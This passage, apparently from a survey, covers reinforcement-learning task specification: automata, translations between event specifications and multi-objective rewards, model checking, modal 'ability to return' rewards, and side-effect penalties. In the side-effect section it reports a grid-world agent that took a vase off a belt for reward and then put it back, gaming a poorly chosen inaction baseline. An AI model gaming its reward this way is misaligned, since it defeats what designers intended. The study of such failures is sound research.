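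Because the agent runs the automaton itself, it can imagine what the same move would have earned in a different memory state. When the robot enters the door room without the key, it can work out that entering with the key would have earned the reward, and learn from both versions. Each move therefore gives one training example for each memory state.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines this technique with hindsight experience replay, in which the agent treats the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal. It also lets designers write arithmetic directly in the formula, instead of writing separate code to link each basic statement to the robot's sensor readings. For example, "pass the checkpoint" becomes $(x+0.2)^2+(y+0.08)^2<0.03^2$, and a general-purpose solver checks at each step whether it is true.

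They compared the two techniques, their combination and plain training on four tasks with a simulated car in a car park, repeating each experiment 20 times. In the hardest task, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park at the right angle in a particular space, which only agents trained with the combination learned to do. In three tasks with a simulated robotic arm, no method was best throughout, though the combination was generally among the best. All runs lasted at most 300 steps, so success could always be determined from a finite history. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies a reward at step 300 by about 0.05, while the evaluation measured the share of successful runs, so training favoured speed more than the evaluation did.

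A formula can be correct and still give an agent too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe a building with nine rooms where the agent has to pass through a middle region on its way to the goal. Part of that region is a trap from which it can't escape. Their program, AutoSpec, divides a task into stages and looks for stages at which the trained agent often fails. It then tries four kinds of change in turn:

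- shrinking the target region to the part the agent has reached, and marking places where it failed as unsafe;
- adding an intermediate stop;
- removing starting points from which the agent failed, such as the trap;
- adding another path to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the changed specification also satisfies the original. Under any policy, the probability of satisfying the original is therefore at least as high as the probability of satisfying the changed one. The proof doesn't rule out that the changed specification rejects runs that satisfy the original. The changes are based on runs the agent has tried, so they may exclude a good solution it hasn't yet found, and the best policy for the changed specification may be worse than the best policy for the original.

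Brozovich and colleagues replace the automaton with a neural network that reads the history and predicts whether the run will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions, using the current state and the first network's internal features in place of the automaton's memory. Brozovich and colleagues prove that these features are enough for an optimal policy if the predictions are accurate and different automaton states always lead to clearly different chances of success.

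That condition can fail. Before the robot has ever opened the door, its estimated chance of success may be close to zero with or without the key. If it has to visit two rooms in either order and stands halfway between them, its chances may be equal whichever room it has already visited, although the two cases require it to go in opposite directions. The network may still learn to distinguish such cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. In the experiments, a simple classifier recovered the automaton state from the features with over 99% accuracy in two tasks with a four-legged robot and 94% accuracy in a grid world.

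One of the robot tasks was to visit two landmarks repeatedly, eventually go to a yellow landmark after any visit to an orange one, and avoid both a red landmark and a second robot. The agent received a reward of 1 each time it completed the specification, and its progress then reset. The new method learned more slowly than two methods that had access to the automaton, but it scored 0.091 averaged over five training runs, compared with their 0.072 and 0.057. These scores measure how often the robot completed the round in 135 seconds. As in Hahn and colleagues' example, a high frequency of completion is not the same as a high probability of continuing forever.

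In the grid world, the agent had to complete one errand $n$ times and then another errand $n$ times for a reward of $n$. No finite automaton can check this for every $n$, because it would have to count without limit.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Predictor, with extra weight on high-scoring runs | 7.37 |
| Predictor, without the extra weight | 1.0 |
| CyclER, with an automaton that counts to 15 | 2.0 |
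| GRPO | 1.0 |
| PPO | 0.98 |

Four of the five training runs of the full method reached $n = 9$, and the fifth stopped at 1. Each errand takes at least 18 steps and an episode lasts 400, so no agent could get beyond $n = 11$. The automaton that counts to 15 therefore covered every possible outcome, and CyclER scored low because it failed to learn, not because of a limit on what its automaton could express. The table also suggests that the predictor alone doesn't explain the improvement, since without the extra weight it did no better than GRPO, a standard algorithm without that weighting.

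## Translating between event specifications and multi-objective rewards

An automaton turns one event into a reward on a larger set of states. An event specification has a list of events and a rule for comparing their probabilities, just as a multi-objective reward has a list of expected returns and a rule for comparing those. A designer can translate each into the other, but translating events into rewards usually requires memory that the original states lack. If runs never end, the standard translation of rewards into events requires infinitely many events.

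### From rewards to events

The delivery robot from the first section gets a reward of 1 for every step in the office. "The robot stays in the office at step $t$" is an event, and under Direct its probability is $1-0.5^t$. Weighting each of these probabilities by $0.9^t$ and adding them up gives

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.75 + 0.729 \times 0.875 + \dots \approx 8.18,$$

which is Direct's expected return.

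Li and Czarnecki show that this works for any Markov reward. Let $E_{t,s,a,s'}$ be the event that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and arrives in $s'$. Exactly one of these events occurs at each step, so the reward at step $t$ is the sum of $R(s,a,s')$ times the indicator of $E_{t,s,a,s'}$ over all transitions. The mean of an indicator is a probability, so averaging over runs gives

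$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\,\sum_{s,a,s'}\gamma^t R(s,a,s')\,P_\pi(E_{t,s,a,s'}).$$

The designer can order policies by this weighted sum in her event specification. If she starts from several rewards, she computes one such sum for each reward, using the same events, and applies her original comparison rule to the results. The derivation holds for any policy, including policies with memory.

The formula needs one event for every transition at every step, which is a countably infinite list. Li and Czarnecki define a task as having a finite list of events and a time limit, so the formula fits their definition only when runs have bounded length. For endless runs, the designer can stop counting after $N$ steps. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, the error is at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the error below 0.001 requires 1,146 steps. An environment with five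 states and two actions has 50 possible transitions at each step, so the designer would need 57,300 events. She could still misrank two policies whose returns differ by less than 0.002.

The designer also has to define the values carefully. In Li and Czarnecki's formula, each micro-objective starts when the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. If she averages only over runs in which it starts, its value is the probability of the transition given that the agent is already in $s$. In the office the robot can only stay, so this value is 1 at every step at which the robot has any chance of being there. The weighted sum for Direct then becomes $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ instead of 8.18, because it ignores the runs in which the robot is still at the depot. The formula is correct only if each value is the probability over all runs, so that a run in which the micro-objective never starts counts as 0.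 Li and Czarnecki's other argument for generality, discussed two sections earlier, works only if such runs count as 1, so no single convention supports both arguments.

A designer who accepts some artificial randomness can rank policies by the probability of a single event and get the same ranking as expected return gives. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 (rescaling them to this range doesn't change the ranking). Let each run end after every step with probability $1-\gamma$, and when it ends, let a light flash with probability equal to the last reward. The probability that the light flashes after step $t$ is $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward at that step, so the total probability of a flash is $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$. For the delivery robot, this is the probability that its last step is in the office, which is 0.818 under Direct and 0.81 under Detour.

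Both versions show that a designer who moves from rewards to events can still express everything she could before. The move doesn't save her any work, because she must still specify the same reward numbers, either as weights in the ordering or as probabilities of a flash.

### A choice that depends on the start

Li and Czarnecki claim that the opposite translation is not always possible, because multi-objective reinforcement learning does not subsume their formalism. Their only reason is that its objectives include no concept of termination. Their example with two starting states gives a better reason.

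In a version of that example where the states are places, a guide robot meets a visitor at the east door or the west door with equal probability. It leads the visitor from either door to the same hall, then chooses between the library and the laboratory. The specification has two events, which are that a visitor from the east door reaches the library, as they want, and that a visitor from the west door reaches the laboratory, as they want. It ranks policies by the Pareto rule.

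| Policy in the hall | Library event, per east visitor | Laboratory event, per west visitor | Each event, over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the door and choose correctly | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Remember the door and choose wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three policies, the robot starts at each door half the time and goes to each room half the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the occupancy measure is therefore 0.5 for each transition from a door to the hall and 0.45 for each transition from the hall to a room. Any Markov reward on these states gives all three policies the same expected return. A vector of any number of such rewards gives them the same vector of expected returns, so no rule for comparing these vectors can distinguish the perfect guide from the one that is always wrong. Giving each reward its own discount factor doesn't help, because the policies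 also agree on the probability of every transition at every step.

Termination does matter, though, if the discount can vary between transitions, as in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because a discount of 0 ends an objective. Suppose one reward gives 1 for going from the hall to the library, with a discount of 1 on the transition from the east door and 0 on the transition from the west door. Its expected return is the probability that the visitor came from the east and reached the library. A second reward, with the doors and rooms swapped, gives the probability that the visitor came from the west and reached the laboratory. These two rewards separate the three policies without memory, so for this example Li and Czarnecki have identified exactly what was missing.

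Variable discounts are not enough in general, because the product of the discounts does not depend on their order. Suppose a careful inspection robot tosses a coin to decide whether to visit room A or room B first, returns to the hall after each visit, and then shows a green light if it visited A first and a red light if it visited B first. A careless robot does the same but chooses its light by a second coin toss. Both orders use the same four transitions before the light, so the reward for the light is multiplied by the same product of discounts. The earlier rewards depend only on the order of the rooms, which has the same distribution for both robots. So any rewards and discounts on the original states give the two robots equal expected returns, even though "A first, then green" has probability 1/2 for the careful robot and 1/4 for the careless one. Li and Czarnecki's claim is therefore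 true even for objectives that can end early.

### Adding the missing memory

The guide robot's problem can be solved by adding one bit of memory to the state in the hall, to record which door was used. "Hall, from the east" and "hall, from the west" are then different states, and the designer can define two separate rewards. The first gives 1 for going from "hall, from the east" to the library, and the second gives 1 for going from "hall, from the west" to the laboratory. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the perfect guide has an expected return of 0.45 on each reward, the coin-tossing guide 0.225 on each, and the guide that is always wrong 0 on each. The Pareto rule now ranks the three guides by their returns in the same way as it ranks them by the events.

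The same method works for any list of events that finite automata can recognise. The designer builds an automaton for each event, as in the previous section, and joins all of them to the state:

$$(s, q_1, q_2, \dots, q_k).$$

Each event that can be confirmed from a finite history gets its own reward function, which gives 1 when the event first occurs and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, every policy's vector of expected returns equals its vector of event probabilities, whether or not the policy has memory, so the designer can keep her ordering unchanged.

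The joined state also records which events have happened together. In the earlier example of a car that speeds on some trips and runs red lights on others, we can therefore reward doing both on the same trip by adding one entry to the reward vector, without adding memory.

The main drawback is the number of states, because the sizes of the automata multiply. Ten events with three memory states each can make the environment $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times larger, although the agent may never reach many of the combinations. Time limits also add many states. An event with a limit of 20 steps needs about 20 memory states for its timer, so three such events with independent timers need about 8,000. If no small automaton recognises an event, the state can contain the whole history as long as runs have bounded length. With five states and two actions, there are up to $10^{10}$ sequences of ten state-action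 pairs.

When a micro-objective starts several times in a run, its value is the average of its returns. The state can count the starts and successes, and the designer can give the average as a reward when the run ends. To pool the starts from all runs instead, she can avoid counters by using two separate rewards, one for every start and one for every success. The comparison rule then divides the expected return for successes by the expected return for starts. In the earlier example, half of all runs had one successful start and the other half had four failed starts. The expected numbers per run are 0.5 successes and 2.5 starts, so the pooled value is 0.2.

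### Which combinations of probabilities are possible

Once every event is defined as reaching certain states, the designer can ask which combinations of probabilities a policy can achieve. Researchers in model checking, the automatic checking of a system against a formal specification, had methods for answering this question more than a decade before micro-objectives. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, take a list of events with required probabilities $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and ask whether some policy gives every event $i$ a probability of at least $r_i$. The achievable set contains all lists of probabilities for which such a policy exists. Its outer edge, where no probability can rise unless another falls, is the Pareto curve.

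In their smallest example, an agent makes one choice among three actions:

| Action | Probability of reaching $P_1$ | Probability of reaching $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can also achieve any weighted average of these three pairs by choosing among the actions at random. The Pareto curve therefore consists of two line segments, from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and from there to (0, 0.8). Suppose the designer requires probabilities of at least 0.3 and 0.6. No single action meets both requirements, but taking $a_3$ with probability 0.6 and $a_2$ with probability 0.4 gives 0.3 and 0.62.

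For larger environments, Etessami and colleagues find such policies with a linear programme. Its unknowns $x(s,a)$ are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, so they form an occupancy measure without discounting. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, and let $F_i$ be the set of target states for event $i$. Reaching any target ends the run. The unknowns must not be negative, and for every state $s$ that is not a target they must satisfy

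$$\sum_a x(s,a) - \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') = \mu(s).$$

This equation says that departures from $s$ minus arrivals in $s$ equal the probability of starting there. The requirement on event $i$ is

$$\sum_{f\in F_i}\sum_{s,a} P(f \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \ge r_i,$$

because the expected number of arrivals in a target is the probability of reaching it when the run ends there. If the programme has a solution, the agent gets its policy by taking action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

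Without discounting, an agent that wanders forever could make some of these counts infinite, so Etessami and colleagues first remove all states from which no target is reachable. The earlier paper *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) studies several discounted rewards, a simpler setting because discounted counts are always finite. It also reduces the question to linear programming.

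### When the agent needs randomness and memory

The linear programme covers only stationary policies, but Etessami and colleagues prove that a policy with memory can't achieve more if every target ends the run (Theorem 3.2). The vectors of probabilities that stationary policies achieve form a convex set. If a policy with memory achieved a vector outside this set, then for some non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ its weighted sum of probabilities would be higher than that of any vector inside. But a weighted sum of probabilities is the expected total of a single reward, given on arrival at a target, and some stationary policy always maximises this total. A policy with memory therefore can't achieve a vector outside the set.

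There may be no weighted sum that reproduces the designer's ordering, but each corner of the achievable set is the best point for some weighted sum, and a deterministic stationary policy achieves it. Reaching the points between corners requires randomness.

A designer may want to avoid random policies, for instance because they are harder to predict. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, for discounted rewards, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any policy achieves a given vector, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the policy must be deterministic and memoryless.

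For events that no finite history can confirm, such as visiting a room again and again, an agent may need memory beyond the original state even in a tiny environment. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, a robot in room A can either stay or leave for room B, from which it never returns. The designer wants a positive probability that the robot visits A forever and a positive probability that it visits B forever. Without memory, the robot must leave A with the same probability at every step. If that probability is positive, the robot visits A forever with probability 0, and if it is zero, the robot never visits B. A deterministic policy fails even with memory, because it produces only one history. The robot therefore needs both randomness and memory, which it can combine by tossing a coin once and remembering the result.

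Etessami and colleagues reduce such tasks to reaching targets. They first join the automata to the state. Then, for each set $R$ of events, they find the states from which the agent can make all the events in $R$ happen with probability 1, and add an extra action there. Taking this action commits the agent to $R$ and leads to a new target $s_R$, which counts as a success for every event in $R$. In the example, the robot can commit to staying or to leaving, each with probability 1/2. The achievable set stays the same (Lemma 5.2), and the linear programme can find the probability of each commitment. With $k$ events, there may be up to $2^k$ new targets.

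### The cost of computing the answer

For a fixed list of events, deciding whether a vector is achievable takes time polynomial in the size of the environment. If the designer writes the events as LTL formulas, the time can be doubly exponential in their length, but the worst-case bound is no higher for several formulas than for one.

Computing the whole Pareto curve is harder. Etessami and colleagues construct environments with $n$ states and only two events in which the curve has at least $n^{c\log n}$ corners for some positive constant $c$. This number grows faster than any polynomial, so no polynomial-time algorithm can list all the corners. However, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the curve. For any $\epsilon > 0$, it computes a set of achievable vectors such that every achievable vector is at most $1+\epsilon$ times some vector in the set in every entry. Its running time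 is polynomial in the size of the environment and in $1/\epsilon$. For example, if $\epsilon = 0.05$ and some policy achieves (0.63, 0.42), the set contains a vector whose entries are at least 0.6 and 0.4.

These results supply much of what Li and Czarnecki left to future work, as long as the transition probabilities are known:

- If the ordering sets a threshold for each event, one linear programme is enough. A limit on a harmful event is a threshold for its not happening.
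- If the events have an order of priority, as in the maze example, the designer can maximise the most important probability, fix it at its highest value, and then maximise the next.
- If the ordering multiplies two probabilities, the best vector in a 5% approximation has a product at least 90% as large as the best possible one, since $1/1.05^2 \approx 0.907$.

There is no such method for an arbitrary ordering. Etessami and colleagues do allow any combination of thresholds with "and", "or" and "not", but the number of linear programmes may grow exponentially with the length of the combination. Engineers can use such combinations to check a system in parts. They can show that one component behaves well with probability 0.99 if its input behaves well with probability 0.999, and then use this guarantee as the assumption when checking the next component.

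If the designer only requires some events to have probability 1 and others to have positive probability, the exact transition probabilities don't matter. Etessami and colleagues' algorithm then works only on the graph of possible transitions and doesn't use linear programming.

A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn the transition probabilities or do without them. Etessami and colleagues note that standard single-reward methods can approximate the Pareto curve by solving a series of weighted sums, though without the same running-time guarantees. A learning algorithm could in principle replace these methods, but Alur and colleagues' impossibility result for "reach A" also applies to lists of several events.

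*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek et al., 2014) shows that deciding whether a vector of long-run average rewards is achievable takes polynomial time, but the time to approximate the Pareto curve grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### What changes if the agent has no memory

Two of the guide robot's three policies remember the door. If the designer considers only stationary policies on the original states, she doesn't need the extra bit. A stationary policy goes to the library with the same probability $p$ whichever door the visitor used, so it serves a share $p$ of east visitors and $1-p$ of west visitors. A reward for going to the library and another for going to the laboratory have expected returns of $0.9p$ and $0.9(1-p)$, so they rank all stationary policies just as the events do. The translation is exact for these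 policies, but they don't include the only policy that serves every visitor.

This works for every event, because the occupancy measure reveals a stationary policy completely. In each state that the agent visits,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} m_\pi(s,a')},$$

and the policy and the environment together determine the probability of every event. For the delivery robot, let $c$ be the entry for charging at the depot and $e$ the entry for driving from it. Each attempt to drive stalls with probability 1/2, so a stationary policy visits the charger before the office with probability

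$$\frac{c}{c + e/2}.$$

The memoryless robot from the first section has $c = 0.5$ and $e \approx 0.91$, and the formula correctly gives 11/21. The robot that tosses a coin once has the same $c$ and $e$, so the formula gives 11/21 for it too, but its true probability is 1/2. The formula also contains the stall probability, so a designer who keeps the original states needs knowledge of the environment in place of the memory that an automaton would add.

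Subramani and colleagues turn this relation between policies and occupancy measures into general theorems. They compare their 17 ways of stating an objective in pairs, 289 ordered pairs in all. One way counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of stationary policies that the other can. Three of their theorems identify groups whose members are equally expressive:

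| Theorem | Equally expressive ways of ranking stationary policies |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | The average of any score on histories; of any function of one return; of any function of several returns |
| 3.3 | A numerical score for the distribution of histories; for the occupancy measure; for a vector of expected returns |
| 3.4 | Any complete ordering of the distributions of histories; of the occupancy measures; of the vectors of expected returns |

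The last two rows differ because some orderings, such as lexicographic ones, don't correspond to any numerical score.

Event specifications are not among the 17, but they can be compared with them. Subramani and colleagues describe a distribution of histories by the probabilities of all finite beginnings of a run. Each of these is the probability of an event, and together they determine the probabilities of all other events. An event specification with a complete ordering and a countable list of events can therefore express exactly what an ordering of distributions of histories can. By Theorem 3.4, a multi-objective reward can express the same things if we compare only stationary policies. So Li and Czarnecki's claim that multi-objective rewards do not subsume events is false for stationary policies if the ordering is complete, but true once policies may have memory.

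Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 may require one reward for each transition. In Li and Czarnecki's example, which has five states and two actions, that would mean $5 \times 2 \times 5 = 50$ rewards, although two were enough for the guide robot. Subramani and colleagues doubt that anyone could specify and optimise so many rewards in practice, and suggest repeating the comparison with a limit on the number of rewards.

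Theorem 3.1 has a different hidden drawback, which comes from the reward that gives every history a unique return. If there are $n$ transitions, the designer can give them rewards of $0, 1, \dots, n-1$ and choose a discount factor below $1/n$. The rewards work like the digits of a number, so later rewards can never make up for a difference in an earlier one. For 50 transitions, the discount factor must be below 0.02. A difference at the tenth step after the first then changes the return by about $10^{-17}$ times the difference in reward, which is lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic.

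### Where the comparison changes for policies with memory

Subramani and colleagues focus on stationary policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them, and discuss policies with memory in an appendix. All their negative results also hold for policies with memory, since a formalism that can't produce an ordering of the stationary policies still can't produce it when there are more policies to rank. Many of their positive results hold too. Theorem 3.1 does because its proof matches scores history by history, regardless of how the agent chooses its actions.

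Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 do not carry over. Among stationary policies, an ordering of occupancy measures can express everything a reward machine can. For policies with memory, the appendix notes that a reward machine can give different returns to two policies with the same occupancy measure, but it doesn't give an example. The guide robot is an example. With a reward machine that records the door and gives a reward of 1 for the right room, the three policies have expected returns of 0.9, 0.45 and 0, even though their occupancy measures are identical.

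The appendix also leaves open whether multi-objective rewards can express every ordering that an LTL formula can once policies have memory. The same example shows that they can't. The formula

$$(\text{east} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{library}) \vee (\text{west} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{laboratory})$$

holds with probability 1, 0.5 and 0 under the three policies, and every multi-objective reward on the original states ranks them equally.

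The choice of states therefore comes before a designer's choice between events and rewards. If the state records everything the events depend on, a vector of rewards expresses them for all policies. If it doesn't, the vector may still rank stationary policies correctly, but there may be better non-stationary policies that the ranking leaves out.

| Translation | Policies it ranks correctly | What the designer must add | Cost |
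|---|---|---|---|
| Expected returns into events | All | An event for each transition at each step, weighted by $\gamma^t R$ | Infinitely many events, or a small error |
| One expected return into one event | All | A random end to each run and a random signal | Artificial chance in the environment |
| Events into rewards on the original states | Stationary only | Up to states × actions × states rewards, and a rule that may be complicated | Knowledge of the transition probabilities |
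| Events into rewards on a larger state | All | An automaton for each event | The sizes of the automata multiply |
| A score on histories into a function of one return | All | A different return for every history | A tiny discount factor and unlimited precision |

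## Requirements on what the agent could do and on its policy as a whole

Every specification so far depends only on the runs a policy produces. Some instructions also depend on runs that could have happened but didn't. A robot that must "always remain able to return to the start" never has to go back, but it must not go anywhere it couldn't come back from. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what must or could be the case. For example, "nothing can travel faster than light" is a modal claim, and it is stronger than "nothing travels faster than light", which only describes what happens.

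### The ability to return

A modal reward $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,P)$ depends on the environment's transition probabilities $P$ as well as on the state and action. For example, an agent could get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it can't reach the start. $P$ determines which states those are.

By Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3, in any one environment some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does. The designer finds it by putting the environment's known probabilities into $R^{\Diamond}$, which leaves a function of the state and action alone. The theorem's second part is that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment unless the modal reward is *vacuous*. This is true by definition, because a modal reward is called vacuous when one ordinary reward ranks policies as it does in all environments. For instance, a delivery reward that doubles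 in buildings with a slow lift is vacuous, since doubling it changes no ranking.

The theorem therefore matters only if useful modal tasks are not vacuous. Suppose a robot starts in a hall between two rooms. In one building, the left door locks behind the robot, and in another, the right door does. The policy Left enters the left room and waits there forever, and the policy Right does the same in the right room. If the robot is instructed to remain able to return to the hall, Right is better than Left in the first building and worse in the second. Yet each policy produces the same history in both buildings, so an ordinary reward gives it the same return in both. The reward therefore ranks the two policies incorrectly in at least one building.

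No event specification gives the right ranking in both buildings either, because every event, meaning a fixed set of histories, has the same probability under Left in both, and likewise under Right. Memory doesn't help, because the robot has the same past to remember in both buildings. If the robot tried the door, the histories would differ and an ordinary reward could penalise a failed attempt, but the instruction also applies to a robot that never tries.

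### Logics that can state possibility

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so it can't state this requirement either. Branching-time logics describe all the ways a run could continue from a given state. The best known is computation tree logic (CTL), in which $\mathsf{EF}\,\text{start}$ means that at least one possible continuation reaches the start. In the first building this formula is true in the right room and false in the left one.

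Applying the logic to a policy requires some care. The formula $\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\text{start}$ means that the start remains reachable however the run continues. Applied to the whole building, it is false if any door locks, even if the robot never goes near that door. If it is applied only to the runs a policy can produce, it is false for Right, under which the robot stays in its room even though it could leave. The designer can instead check $\mathsf{EF}\,\text{start}$ in every state of the building, label the states where it holds, and require the robot to stay in labelled states. That requirement is an ordinary "always" formula, so the logic is needed only for the labels, which change with the building.

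In CTL, a way back counts even if it works only once in a million attempts. The probabilistic version, PCTL, can require a way back that works with probability at least, say, 0.99. Skalse and Abate suggest letting a reward depend on whether such formulas are true, and cite a method by Wang and colleagues (2020) that uses reinforcement learning to check them.

### Does the designer need more than one environment?

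A designer with only one building could rely on the first part of Theorem 3, but Skalse and Abate argue that she would then have to list every state from which the robot can return, which is laborious and takes detailed knowledge of the environment. They think this goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, where much of the point is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped.

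The labour of labelling locations is a weak objection if the designer has a map, because a computer can search backwards from the start and label thousands of them almost instantly. A stronger objection is that she may not know which doors lock. She could then still write down the instruction, but not the reward.

Skalse and Abate also argue that modal instructions are safer when an agent trains in a simulation and then works in the real world. An agent that only has to avoid unsafe states may learn to pass right beside them, so a small error in the simulation could cause an accident. An agent that has to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one keeps some distance. This helps with small errors, but if the simulation leaves out a hazard, the agent's estimate of what it could do will also be wrong.

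An agent can also estimate its abilities while it learns. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate restrict modal rewards to those that depend on $P$ only through *affordances*. An affordance is a side task with its own reward and discount factor, and its optimal value $V_1^*(s)$ measures how well the agent could do that task from $s$. For the ability to return, the side task gives 1 for entering the start, with a discount factor close to 1, and the agent's actual reward is

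$$R(s,a,s')\cdot\tanh\big(V_1^*(s')\big).$$

The second factor is close to 1 if the agent can easily return and 0 if it can't. The formula works only if the task reward $R$ is never negative. With a reward of −1 for every step, an agent that locks itself in receives 0 from then on, which is more than it would receive if it could still return.

For "never enter a state from which you could quickly enter an unsafe one", the side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor such as 0.7. The designer subtracts the side task's value from the task reward. If entering an unsafe state ends the run and the agent can reach one with certainty, the penalty is 1 when that state is one step away, 0.24 when it is five steps away and 0.04 when it is ten.

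The agent learns the side task by Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best policy even while the agent follows a different one. The method needs these estimates because the reward depends on what the agent could do. As the estimates converge, so does the reward computed from them. Skalse and Abate expect the method to find an optimal policy in small environments if the agent keeps exploring, but they give no full proof and do not test it. An agent that learns from experience also has to go through some doors to find out that they lock behind it, so it should explore where someone can let it out.

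### Penalties for side effects

If the state describes the whole room, an agent that can return to the starting state hasn't done anything irreversible. Researchers have therefore required agents to remain able to return there, to keep them from doing needless damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with this requirement. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a strict rule forbids the omelette however large the reward. And if a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer, the starting state becomes unreachable once she eats it, so the robot has an incentive to take the sushi away first.

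They use a penalty instead of a strict rule, so that a large enough reward can outweigh it:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The measures start from reachability,

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r=1$, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. *Unreachability* is $1-R(s;s')$, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. *Relative reachability* asks how many states the agent has lost access to:

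$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Suppose a room contains three vases, and a robot can break any of them but repair none. Ignoring the robot's position, there are eight states, and all are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, breaking two leaves two, and breaking all three leaves one. With the intact room as baseline and $\gamma_r=1$, unreachability is 1 whether one, two or three vases are broken, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 respectively. Each broken vase adds half as much as the one before, and in a room with more vases the tenth would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

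Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed another measure, attainable utility, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It compares how well the agent could do on each of a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other reward functions:

$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|.$$

According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), these rewards can even be random. In simple environments, agents that preserved their ability to pursue such random rewards avoided side effects, although nobody had specified what counts as a side effect.

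All three measures depend on the transition probabilities, so the penalties are modal. Krakovna and colleagues compared them in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it back. The agents trained by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds. On a scale where 0 means the box ends up in the corner and 1 is optimal, agents with no penalty or the unreachability penalty scored 0, and agents with either of the other penalties scored close to 1. The unreachability penalty fails here because pushing the box in any direction incurs the full penalty. Even if the agent pushes the box back from the side, the agent ends up on the wrong side of it.

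For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score. Unreachability therefore failed at every value they tried. The other two penalties succeeded, so a suitable $\beta$ exists for each, but the researchers chose it using a score that already measured the behaviour they wanted, and a designer may not have such a score.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. An *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, and a *stepwise* baseline is the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing in the last step only. The table gives scores for relative reachability with $\gamma_r=0.99$:

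| Grid world | No penalty | Starting state as baseline | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on its way to a customer | 0.8 | 0 | Good | Good |
| Vase about to fall off a belt | 0.98 | Good | 0 | Good |
| Box in the way | 0 | Good | Good | Good |

In the vase world, the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline counts the intact vase as a side effect. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline avoids this by penalising each action only once, when the agent takes it. However, it can miss some side effects. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalised for spilling it.

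These results give Skalse and Abate's reply some support. The same formula worked in all three worlds, and the agents learned from experience which states they could reach, so nobody had to list them. But the agents relied on a perfect simulator to find out what would happen if they did nothing. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, so 10,000 states require 100 million comparisons.

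### Objectives on how often the agent visits each state

Other requirements concern the policy as a whole without mentioning what is possible. A designer may want a robot to divide its time evenly between rooms, or to behave like a human demonstrator. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure $m_\pi$, but these goals are nonlinear functions of it. *Convex reinforcement learning* studies objectives of the form

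$$\max_\pi f(m_\pi),$$

where $f$ is concave (or, equivalently, the agent minimises a convex function). Subramani and colleagues note that without the restriction on curvature, this is the same as scoring occupancy measures in any way at all.

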